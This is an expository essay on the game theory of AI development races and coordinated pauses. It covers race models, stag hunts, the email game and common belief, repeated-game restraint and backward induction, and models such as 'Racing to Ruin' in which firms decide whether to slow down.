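Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When enmity is at its maximum, public capabilities are the most dangerous condition, and their risk relative to the other conditions increases as µ grows. Doubling µ cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private, because danger arises only if both developers are weak. Doubling µ roughly halves the risk when capabilities are public, because danger arises whenever the developers are close to each other in capability.

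In the last row, the risk is lower when developers can see one another's capabilities than when they cannot. Capability matters so little there that almost any developer gambles if it cannot see its rival's, while a runner-up that can see the leader's, and has little enmity towards it, gives up unless it is very close. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless call the general pattern a "curse of too much information".

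### When openness makes a race safer

Luck plays no part in that contest, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model to include it. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. In the limit of infinite m, the developer with the higher score always wins, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

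In this more general model, a state's knowledge of its own capability still never reduces the risk. But whether publishing both capabilities reduces it depends on m. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. If m is low, even a close rival gains little by cutting safety, so publishing capabilities mostly reassures states. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information lowers the risk when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher. The increase can be small. At the same settings, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe the limit of perfect decisiveness, give a risk of about 49% in both conditions.

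Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles but offered no proof. The US Air Force believed America was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved Soviet progress when the two sides were close, and it led President Eisenhower to prioritise a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race with its rivals. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because nobody can measure how decisive a past race was and each episode had other causes.

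Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they spent heavily to build one sooner. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would help early in the race and do harm near the end.

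Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state that expects rapid progress probably also believes the race is decisive. By that measure, AI may already be in the dangerous range, because, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The measure is loose, since progress can be fast and still unpredictable, but it is a reason for outside evaluators to take some care over what they publish. An evaluator could certify a company's precautions without revealing how far ahead or behind the company is.

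In both models the developers choose their safety levels separately and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may hinder the trust that an agreement requires. Ignorance is no longer an advantage when a developer is deciding whether to join a pause, because it needs to know what its rivals will do.

### How sure a developer must be

Consider two developers with these payoffs, A's on the left and B's on the right:

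| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −4, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to do whatever the other does. If A thinks that B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4, and racing is worth 2p. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing only if A is at least 80% confident that B will pause.

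In the notation used for the prisoner's dilemma, the required confidence in any stag hunt is

(P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)].

Here a developer that pauses while the other races loses P − S = 4, and one that races while the other pauses loses only R − T = 1. The threshold is high because the first loss is four times the second.

Both developers prefer mutual pausing, but mutual racing is risk-dominant, in the sense defined by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game of this size, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against a rival who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Against such a rival, pausing yields an average of −0.5 and racing yields 1. Racing is risk-dominant whenever a developer needs more than 50% confidence that its rival will pause before pausing itself. In the earlier stag hunt, with t at 2 and s at 0, the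 threshold was exactly 50% and neither equilibrium was risk-dominant.

Risk dominance measures how far the payoffs favour racing when neither side knows what to expect. It does not prove that developers will race, since mutual pausing is still an equilibrium. Policy can also change the payoffs. If an authority fines every racer an amount f, the threshold falls to (4 − f)/5. A fine above 1.5 makes pausing risk-dominant, but only a fine above 4 makes it dominant. Compensating a developer that pauses alone also lowers the threshold. If compensation reduced that developer's loss from 4 to 0.5, the threshold would be one third.

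Without such help, each developer has to be confident that the other will pause, and that depends on what the other believes about it. B may be willing to pause but race anyway because it doubts that A trusts it enough to pause. B could correct A's view by sending a message, but B would then need to know that A had received it.

### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced a puzzle of this kind in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have not yet planned an attack, and neither will attack without being certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

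General A sends General B a proposal to attack at dawn. A cannot rely on B to attack until a reply confirms that the proposal arrived. But B knows this, so B cannot rely on A until a further message confirms that the reply arrived. However many confirmations they exchange, whoever sent the last one does not know whether it arrived.

A short proof shows that no plan can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan does, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack under that plan. The number cannot be zero, because the generals do not attack without communicating. The sender of the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the recipient would then attack too. The generals would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, which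 contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

The same proof applies to two developers who will each stop only if certain that the other is stopping at the same moment. If their messages can get lost, they will never stop, even if every message arrives.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, traced the failure to a lack of common knowledge. They proved that any plan that guarantees a joint attack must make the attack common knowledge when it happens. They also proved that over an unreliable channel, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages delivered. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

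Even perfectly reliable delivery may not be enough. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender can't tell which. After one second, the sender knows that the recipient has it. But for all the recipient knows, the message arrived at once, so the recipient has to wait a second after getting it to be sure that the sender knows this. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the two never reach every level. A shared clock removes the problem, because the sender can write the time on the message and both then know when the second has passed.

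### The electronic mail game

Gray's generals need certainty, but the developers in the example need only 80% confidence. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that coordination can fail even under this weaker requirement.

His structure can be adapted to a pause. With probability 0.51, AI is safe and racing is best for each developer whatever the other does, and a developer that pauses alone again loses 4. With probability 0.49, AI is dangerous and the payoffs are those in the stag hunt above. The probabilities are those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only A learns which is true. If AI is dangerous, A's computer automatically notifies B's, B's computer automatically confirms receipt, and A's confirms the confirmation. The confirmations continue until a message is lost, and each message has a small probability ε of being lost. Each developer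 sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and then chooses whether to pause.

The number of messages makes no difference, because both developers race in every case:

- If A's computer has sent nothing, A knows that AI is safe, and it races.
- If B's has received nothing, then either AI is safe, which has probability 0.51, or the first message went missing, which has probability 0.49ε. The first explanation is much likelier, so B races.
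- If A's has sent one message and received no reply, either the message went missing, with probability ε, or B's reply did, with probability (1 − ε)ε. A lost message is slightly likelier than a lost reply, and B races if it received nothing. A is therefore less than 50% confident that B will pause, and it races.
- If B's has sent one reply and heard nothing more, B faces the same calculation. Its reply is more likely to have gone missing than A's next message, and A races if it got no reply. So B races too.

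The same argument applies to every higher number of messages. After a thousand messages, both developers know that AI is dangerous, each knows that the other knows, and so on for hundreds of levels. They still both race and get a payoff of 0, because their knowledge stops at some level. If the danger were common knowledge, which has no such limit, they could both pause and get 3. Rubinstein called the example paradoxical.

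### How far the theorems reach

Every step in the email game depends on how likely a developer waiting for a reply thinks it is that its own last message went missing. That probability is 1/(2 − ε), just over one half. The argument therefore works only if a developer must be more than about 50% confident that the other will pause in order to pause itself, meaning that racing is risk-dominant. If the payoffs set this threshold at 40% and messages rarely went missing, developers that had learned of the danger could pause.

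The automatic confirmations also do harm. Suppose A sends one message, which arrives 99% of the time, and B cannot reply. A is then 99% confident that B knows of the danger, and B, if it receives the message, is certain that A knows, so both can pause. But if A expects a confirmation and none arrives, A has a reason to doubt that B received the message.

A neutral mediator can also solve the problem. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes one who informs both players, so that neither knows more than the other. They can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs. If the mediator notifies each developer separately and each message has a probability ε of being lost, a developer who hears of the danger can be 1 − ε confident that the other has heard too. If each needs to be at least 80% confident of this to pause,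 they can both do so as long as no more than a fifth of the messages are lost.

According to *Faulty Communication*, the bad result still holds in versions of the game with more realistic message timing, and in versions with larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. A series of bilateral talks may therefore achieve less than a single meeting of all the developers.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed common belief as a substitute for common knowledge. A fact is common belief at level p if everyone is at least p confident of it, everyone is at least p confident that everyone is, and so on. In practice, this is established by finding a public event, such as an announcement, where everyone is at least p confident, whenever it happens, that it has happened and at least p confident of the fact. *Relaxing Common Belief*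 (2021) describes this work as an important breakthrough because the players in earlier models behaved unrealistically when they were close to common knowledge.

In the version with a single message, the danger is common belief at the 99% level once the message has arrived. The developers need only 80% to pause, so a pause is possible. In the email game, the danger never becomes common belief at any level above one half, because whatever number of messages the developers set as the threshold for pausing, some developer at that threshold thinks the exchange more likely than not stopped one message earlier.

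Long chains of near-certainty about what other developers believe are no substitute for common belief. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996) separates common belief from the looser condition of iterated belief. A fact can almost always meet the looser condition at a high level of confidence and yet never be common belief, even at a level only slightly above one half. Developers who want to pause should therefore put less effort into confirming each other's confirmations and more into creating one event that none of them is likely to miss.

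The coordinated attack theorem also has conditions that a pause in AI development would not have to meet. A pause meant to last for months does not require everyone to stop in the same second. Halpern and Moses show that a weaker form of common knowledge is enough for actions that need only happen within a fixed time of each other, and that a broadcast can produce this knowledge if it reliably reaches everyone within that time. If messages can still go missing, however, no plan guarantees even that the second general will eventually follow the first. But a plan can make it highly probable. If each messenger independently has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, sending ten leaves one chance in ten billion that none arrives.

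Governments and large companies have much better channels than this, so lost messages are unlikely to be what stops them from pausing. Getting developers to believe the messages they receive is a harder problem, and detecting a broken promise is harder still.

### Public statements and trial steps

An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them only what they already know. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about two children, Alice and Bob, who both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. So she must be muddy,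 and Bob reasons the same way about himself. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out, because neither would have known that the other had been told.

John Schulman applied the same idea to *Pacing the Frontier* in his comment about common knowledge. Many employees may have thought privately for years that coordination mechanisms might be needed. A public list of names shows each company that senior people at its competitors think so too, and that everyone else can see this.

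However, the statement makes only a limited amount common knowledge. The signatories' comments on its website are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's position, and no company committed to pausing if the others did. In the example, a developer needs 80% confidence in what its rival will do, and the signature of the rival's chief scientist is weak evidence of that. A public commitment from every company to pause if the rest did would be direct evidence. Schulman also wanted the companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

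A pause can also begin with a trial. Suppose that B either restrains for as long as A does or races whatever happens, and A thinks the chance that B is the cooperative type is q. The developers start with a step one tenth the size of the full pause, with payoffs one tenth as large, and each sees what the other did before they go further. If A restrains in the trial, it eventually gets 3 from a cooperative B and loses 0.4 to an uncooperative one, so it expects

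3q − 0.4(1 − q).

If developer A races, it gains 0.2 when developer B is cooperative, and B then races too. A's expected gain from racing is therefore 0.2q, where q is the probability that B is cooperative. Restraint is the better choice for A if q is at least 12.5%, whereas an immediate full pause would require q to be at least 80%.

The step's small size alone would not lower the threshold, because all four payoffs shrink in proportion. A can accept worse odds because it risks little before finding out what B is like. This works if B's behaviour in the trial is a good guide to what it does afterwards. A rival that would rather race against a pauser than join the pause could hold back during the trial and race once there was more to gain.

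## Repeated dealings and the problem of the last move

A rival that restrains in a small trial has a reason to keep restraining afterwards if racing would lead others to stop restraining from then on. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, there are no later rounds to consider, so both developers race. If they play repeatedly, mutual restraint can become an equilibrium, depending on whether they can foresee a last round and whether one of them can win the whole contest by cheating.

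### How future losses deter racing

Suppose that T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, and that the developers play repeatedly with no fixed end. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which they show restraint until either one races, then race forever.

A developer that always restrains gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. One that races gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that restraint is at least as good when

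3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

or δ ≥ 0.5. In any prisoner's dilemma, the lowest δ at which grim trigger works is (T − R)/(T − P). The threat to race forever is credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

A round is the time a developer needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. If a developer values each month's payoff at 95% of the previous month's, it loses by racing if its rival responds within 13 months, and gains if the response takes 14 months or more.

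Restraint can also be an equilibrium in a game that is certain to end eventually, if nobody knows which round will be the last. If the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round for unrelated reasons, it lasts five rounds on average, and a developer multiplies the next round's payoff by 0.8δ instead of δ. With δ at 0.95, this comes to 0.76, still well above 0.5.

### The folk theorem

The general result is the folk theorem, which owes its name to having circulated among game theorists without a formal publication, according to *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023). *Refundable Deposits* (2026) describes a version that Friedman proved in 1971, in which players punish a cheat by returning permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, it covers every pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play could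 produce and that gives each developer more than P. Each such pair is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. The theorem assumes that:

- the game has no known last round;
- the players are patient;
- each player sees what the others have done;
- the others can still punish a player that has cheated.

Mutual restraint is only one of these equilibria. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) points out that racing in every round, whatever has happened before, is another. It remains an equilibrium however patient the developers are, because a developer gains nothing by holding back when its rival will always race.

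Lopsided agreements can also be stable. If B always restrains while A races every second round, A averages 4 and B only 1.5. A patient B will still accept this if the alternative is 1. The folk theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible among patient developers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will restrain or share the burden fairly.

### Why a known last round undoes restraint

Suppose the developers agree to a twelve-month pause from January through December, with monthly inspections, and will have no dealings after it ends. In December, both race because there is no later round in which anyone could punish them. In November, both know that they will race in December whatever happens, so they have nothing to lose by racing now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month back to January. Ignoring discounting, each developer gets 12 over the year instead of 36.

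This method of reasoning from the end is called backward induction. It proves that if a game has a known last round and its one-round version has a single equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to play that one-round equilibrium in every round. The result holds for any finite number of rounds, so a hundred-year pause would unravel just as a twelve-month pause does.

However, the expiry date of a pause is not necessarily the last round. After it ends, the companies that paused will usually still share suppliers, customers and regulators, and governments will still trade with each other. The theorem applies only if there is a known date after which no response could hurt a cheater.

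Many people find the conclusion hard to believe, and theorists call the problem the backward induction paradox. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) raises the question of what a player should conclude if its opponent cooperates in the first round. Backward induction rules out such cooperation, so a player that sees it can no longer be sure its opponent reasons that way, and has less reason to expect racing in later rounds.

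### Where the unravelling stops

The proof fails at the first step if the game is a stag hunt, because mutual restraint is then an equilibrium of the last round by itself. Developers can therefore restrain themselves in every round.

Developers can also sustain restraint in a game with a known last round when restraint is not an equilibrium of the one-round game, provided that the last round has a better and a worse equilibrium. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna proved a folk theorem for such games in 1985. For example, the developers in the game above could also have a third option, an all-out sprint that ignores safety. If both sprint, each gets −2, and a developer that does anything else against a sprinter gets −3. A developer gains by sprinting only if the other sprints. The one-round game now has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both sprint.

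In a two-round game, the developers can agree to restrain in the first round and race in the second, but to sprint in the second if anyone raced in the first. Keeping to the agreement yields 3 + 1 = 4, while racing in the first round yields 5 − 2 = 3, so restraint holds until the final round. After a breach, however, both developers would be better off forgiving it and racing instead of sprinting. If they expect to do that, the threat of sprinting does not deter a breach.

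David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about whether everyone is fully rational can be enough for players to cooperate in a finite prisoner's dilemma. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the game must be long enough or an irrational opponent likely enough, and the payoffs must satisfy some simple inequalities.

In the twelve-month example, suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is committed to grim trigger, and that otherwise B will race throughout. If A also races throughout, it gets 16 from a committed B and 12 from an uncommitted one, or 12.4 on average. If A follows grim trigger, it gets 36 from a committed B and 11 from an uncommitted one, or 13.5 on average, so A restrains at first. Grim trigger is better for A than racing throughout as long as A is more than about 5% confident that B is committed, or about 0.5% in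 a game of a hundred rounds. But if A restrains at first, an uncommitted B does better by imitating a committed one for a while, so racing from the start is no longer an equilibrium.

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, gets a similar result by restricting what players can plan. In his "simple Nash equilibrium", a player chooses one probability of following grim trigger and has to use it in every round. A developer therefore can't plan to race only in December, because lowering the probability for December also makes it more likely to race in January. Full restraint over H rounds is an equilibrium if and only if

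(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

With the payoffs here, three rounds are enough. The restriction might suit an organisation that follows standing rules and rarely revises them, but it suits a board of directors less well, since directors who know when an agreement expires can act differently in its last month.

Developers could also change the payoffs of the last round. *Refundable Deposits* shows that a deposit mechanism can considerably enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes in a finite game. In a simple case, each developer could deposit 3 with a neutral party and get it back only after restraining in every round. A developer that raced in December would then gain 2 but lose its deposit of 3.

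### When a cheat can win for good

Punishment deters only if it arrives in time. Suppose that a developer that races against a restrained rival has a probability w of winning the whole contest before the rival can respond, and that victory is worth 5 a round forever. If it doesn't win, both race from the next round on and get 1. The cheat's average payoff in each later round is 5w + (1 − w), or 1 + 4w, so restraint holds when

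3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 4w),

which rearranges to δ ≥ 1/[2(1 − w)].

| Chance that a cheat wins (w) | Lowest δ that supports restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

When w exceeds 0.5, even perfectly patient players cannot sustain restraint. A player who cheats can then expect a payoff of more than 3 in each later round, so valuing future payoffs gives players a reason to race.

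The limit depends on the size of the prize. If victory is worth V a round, a perfectly patient developer restrains only if wV + (1 − w) is at most 3. For V above 3, this means that

w ≤ 2/(V − 1).

The highest tolerable w is 10% when V is 21, and 1% when V is 201. If V is 3 or less, even certain victory does not tempt a patient developer, because mutual restraint already gives it at least as much.

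Seven proves a related theorem about a game in which a single defection always ends the relationship. Two players share a growing resource, and in each round they either preserve it or liquidate it. A player that liquidates alone gets five times what the other gets, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Under the theorem's conditions, both players liquidate in the first round, even if the game could go on forever.

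In his example, the income from preservation grows steadily, but the prize for liquidation eventually grows faster. With δ at 0.99, preserving the resource forever would be worth 10,000 to each player. From round 66 onwards, however, a player could get more by liquidating alone than from all the remaining income, so permanent preservation is not an equilibrium. If both planned to liquidate in some later round, each would do better to liquidate one round earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so both liquidate in the first round and each ends up with 5.44.

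The theorem requires the value of continuing to become negligible relative to the prize. Suppose instead that preservation always yields 1 a round, liquidating alone always yields 5, and δ is 0.9. Preserving forever is then worth 10, so the loss of future income is enough to deter cheating, and both players can preserve the resource even though a cheat would go unpunished.

### "Why I Think Pause is Impossible"

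*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. Its author argues that a pause could work only if four conditions held, and that none of them does:

- the game continues indefinitely;
- rivals can verify each other's compliance;
- pausing is rational for a developer that cannot estimate the relevant probabilities;
- uncertainty favours caution.

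The claim about the horizon assumes a capability threshold beyond which a developer's lead reinforces itself and its rivals have to capitulate. The author argues that nobody could have won the Cold War in secret, because the other side would have detected a nuclear strike within minutes and retaliated. A developer that crosses the threshold ends the game, so the folk theorem no longer applies.

In a footnote, the author bases this on the claim that the game must have a positive chance of never ending. The folk theorem doesn't require that. A game with a 20% chance of ending after each round is certain to end eventually, and it still supports restraint. The footnote also argues, more persuasively, that this game ends because a player chooses to win it and is rewarded for doing so. Grim trigger can fail in that case, depending on w and V. If a developer that cheats has only a 10% chance of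 winning before its rivals respond, and victory is worth 5 a round, patient developers can still sustain restraint.

The essay describes the prize as astronomically large, which would make the tolerable w tiny. A reader objected that the AI itself might win, in which case the developer that cheated would lose too. The author conceded that V would then be a lottery instead of a clear reward. Suppose a winner who keeps control of the AI gets 5 a round and one who loses control gets −15. V is then 5 − 20k, where k is the chance of losing control. If k is above 10%, V is below 3, and a patient developer would not break the pause even if it were certain to come first.

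The argument about rationality uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing without probabilities. Regret is the difference between the payoff a player got and the best it could have got, and a player following the rule picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. The author argues that a developer that pauses risks permanent subordination, while one that defects risks only the penalty for being caught. The author concludes that no rational actor can choose to pause "regardless of how dangerous they think superintelligence might be".

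That conclusion leaves out the danger from the developer's own system. In the earlier example, where victory was worth 1, defeat −1 and doom −9, a developer that pauses can regret it by at most 1, because it might have won instead of staying at 0, or drawn level instead of losing. A developer that races and causes a doom that pausing would have prevented regrets it by 9. Under minimax regret, the developer should therefore pause. Because this result depends on the stakes, racing is not dominant.

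The essay also claims that a developer can rationally pause only if it is nearly certain that its rival won't defect. The certainty required depends on the payoffs, however, and 80% was enough in the earlier stag hunt. The essay's stronger point is that each step of progress lowers the cost of reaching the threshold, so the incentive to defect grows over time. If everyone can foresee a date on which w will pass the tolerable limit, that date acts as a last round, and the expectation of defection then undermines restraint in the rounds before it. A pause may have such a date if chips and algorithms keep improving, but it need not if it stops those improvements too.

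Apart from verification, the essay identifies conditions under which a pause would fail but does not show that they hold. Its author tentatively suggests that rival countries develop AI jointly so that they reach the threshold together. In the example, this would reduce what any one country could gain by breaking away.

### When stopping is permanent

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain why such an agreement is so hard to achieve.

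In this model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would end all profits. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

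Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible because rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much. This assumption fits an agreement to dismantle data centres better than a six-month pause, after which a company would still have its chips and most of its staff. They leave restarting to future work.

They first assume that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that the firms' rationality is common knowledge. A firm whose rival has stopped for good keeps advancing only while the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the hazard. Two equally advanced firms that each treated the other's technology as frozen would therefore stop at a certain level, and no equilibrium exceeds that ceiling. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue. Backward induction rules out restraint in the prisoner's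 dilemma, where the last player to move wants to race, but it produces restraint here because the last firm still racing wants to stop.

The ceiling may still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of technology, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Each firm's share of the prize depends on its lead. Stopping together at a technology level of 1.0 would maximise the firms' joint value, with a 22% chance of disaster on the way there. But each firm also wants a larger share, which raises the ceiling to 3.5. In one equilibrium, both firms continue to the ceiling, by which point the chance of disaster is 78%. The technology also always reaches at least the level at which a monopolist would stop.

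If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the one that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, although there are still others in which both stop. Both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if detection is fast enough and profits and the hazard meet some further conditions. Each would prefer to stop second, so they overshoot the ceiling, but the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

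In another example, disaster takes one unit of time on average if the race continues. Racing forever is worth 1.2 times a firm's current annual profits, and stopping together is worth 10 times. For racing forever to be an equilibrium, a rival would have to take more than 15 units on average to find out that a firm had stopped. When disaster is this close, a firm will stop first even if its rival is slow to find out.

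Doubts about the rival do more harm. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops. With the same payoffs and an average delay of 2, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- below about 9%, rational firms race forever in every equilibrium;
- between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria;
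- above 17%, every equilibrium gives two rational firms some chance of stopping.

Even above 17%, that chance may be small at first. The upper limit on the probability that both race forever is inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling the odds from the threshold reduces the limit to one quarter.

Faster detection has two opposite effects. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But if the firms have agreed to stop at the same moment, it also encourages each to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, because the wait will be short. If both wait, neither stops and no confirmation ever comes. When each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational, the results are as follows:

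| Average delay | Rational firms' behaviour |
|---|---|
| 3 | stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 | they race forever in every equilibrium |
| 0.5 | they have at least about a 3% chance of stopping in every equilibrium |

Cutting the delay from 3 to 1 would therefore remove the only chance of stopping, unless the firms also trusted each other more.

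## The limits of restraint under a shared risk of disaster

Fudenberg and Koh assumed in *Racing to Ruin* that a firm that stops can never start again. But under an agreement to pace, every party keeps developing and could speed up at any time. They built a second model for this case, which Gan describes as two firms choosing how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. Its central result is that firms cannot sustain permanent pacing when the danger is too low compared with the profits from speed, whatever they threaten to do in response to cheating.

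### Two firms and a rising threshold

At any moment there is a highest capability that is safe. This threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Each firm chooses how fast to raise its own capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Two firms at the threshold can pace by advancing at speed g.

Neither firm is in danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a hazard that depends on that firm's distance above the threshold and never falls as the distance grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger came from developing the technology, so it ended once both firms stopped. Here it comes from having technology that is not yet safe, so pausing above the threshold remains dangerous until the technology becomes safe.

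A firm with capability x, whose rival has capability y, earns profits of

e^(αx − βy)

per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, which must exceed α − β or the value of racing without danger would be infinite.

Suppose that the firms start level, on the threshold, and each currently earns 1. If both pace, profits grow at rate g(α − β) without danger, which is worth

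1/[r − g(α − β)]

to each firm. If both race, profits grow at rate α − β, but the firms leave the threshold behind. With a constant hazard λ, this is worth

1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

The hazard acts like extra discounting, because a profit that disaster may wipe out is worth less today. If the hazard rises during the race, the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

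The two expressions imply that joint racing is worth more than joint pacing when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing.

### How much danger restraint requires

The main theorem concerns Markov perfect equilibria. These are subgame-perfect equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current situation, meaning the two capabilities and the threshold, and not to how it came about. The theorem has three parts:

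- if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing in every situation is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has level firms on the threshold pacing forever;
- if it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or equals either limit, there is an equilibrium with pacing and another in which both firms always race;
- if it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not.

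In this example, the unit of time is a decade, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 5. The discount rate is steep, at 50% a year. Profits grow by 5% a year if both firms pace and 10% a year if both race. The lower limit is a hazard of 0.5, or 5% a year, and the upper limit is a hazard of 1.0, or 10% a year. Pacing is worth 0.222 to each firm whatever the hazard, since pacing firms never face it.

| Constant hazard | Value of joint racing | Chance of disaster in the first decade of racing | Result |
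|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.233 | 26% | permanent pacing is impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.208 | 55% | pacing and racing are both equilibria |
| 1.2 | 0.192 | 70% | pacing is an equilibrium, always racing is not |

The upper limit depends on what a leader would gain by slowing down alone. A leader that paces while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α and escapes the hazard. In the example, pacing is worth 0.2 per unit of current profit to a leader so far ahead that its rival will not catch up. Racing is worth 0.208 when the hazard is 0.8, so the leader prefers to race, and 0.192 when the hazard is 1.2, so it prefers to pace.

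The two limits differ by (1 − g)β, so they differ only because each firm's progress harms the other. If β were zero, there would be no range of hazards in which both firms would rather pace but could get stuck in a race.

When risk is high, the third part of the theorem excludes an equilibrium in which the firms race in every situation, because a leader on the threshold would rather pace. Gan summarises this as high risk ruling out perpetual racing, which is broader than what the theorem shows. The theorem does not prove that level firms will pace whenever the danger is high, so restraint between them is possible but not guaranteed. If two level firms are racing and one slows down, the other becomes the leader and keeps the danger exactly as high as before, so the slower firm loses profits without making anyone safer.

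Faster progress in safety lowers both limits. With a hazard of 0.3, permanent pacing becomes possible once g reaches 0.7, because the firms then give up less growth by staying safe.

Patience matters only if the hazard rises during the race. With a constant hazard, patient and impatient firms face the same limits. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 per decade of racing. When r is 5, the effective hazard is 0.42 and permanent pacing is impossible. When r is 2, the firms give more weight to the dangerous later years, so the effective hazard is 0.83 and permanent pacing becomes possible.

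### Why threats fail below the lower limit

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of future racing can deter cheating. A short proof shows that this threat does not deter cheating below the lower limit.

Suppose both firms are level on the threshold and one races forever. Its rival cannot advance faster than speed 1, so the racing firm always stays level or ahead. It alone therefore determines the danger, which is the same as if both had raced. Its profits are at least as high as in a joint race, because its rival is never more advanced than it would have been in one. The racing firm thus gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

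With a hazard of 0.3, a racing firm is guaranteed at least 0.233, while permanent pacing gives it only 0.222. The proof makes no assumption about how the rival responds, so no pattern of rewards or punishments between the two firms, including immediate or delayed retaliation, can reverse the result.

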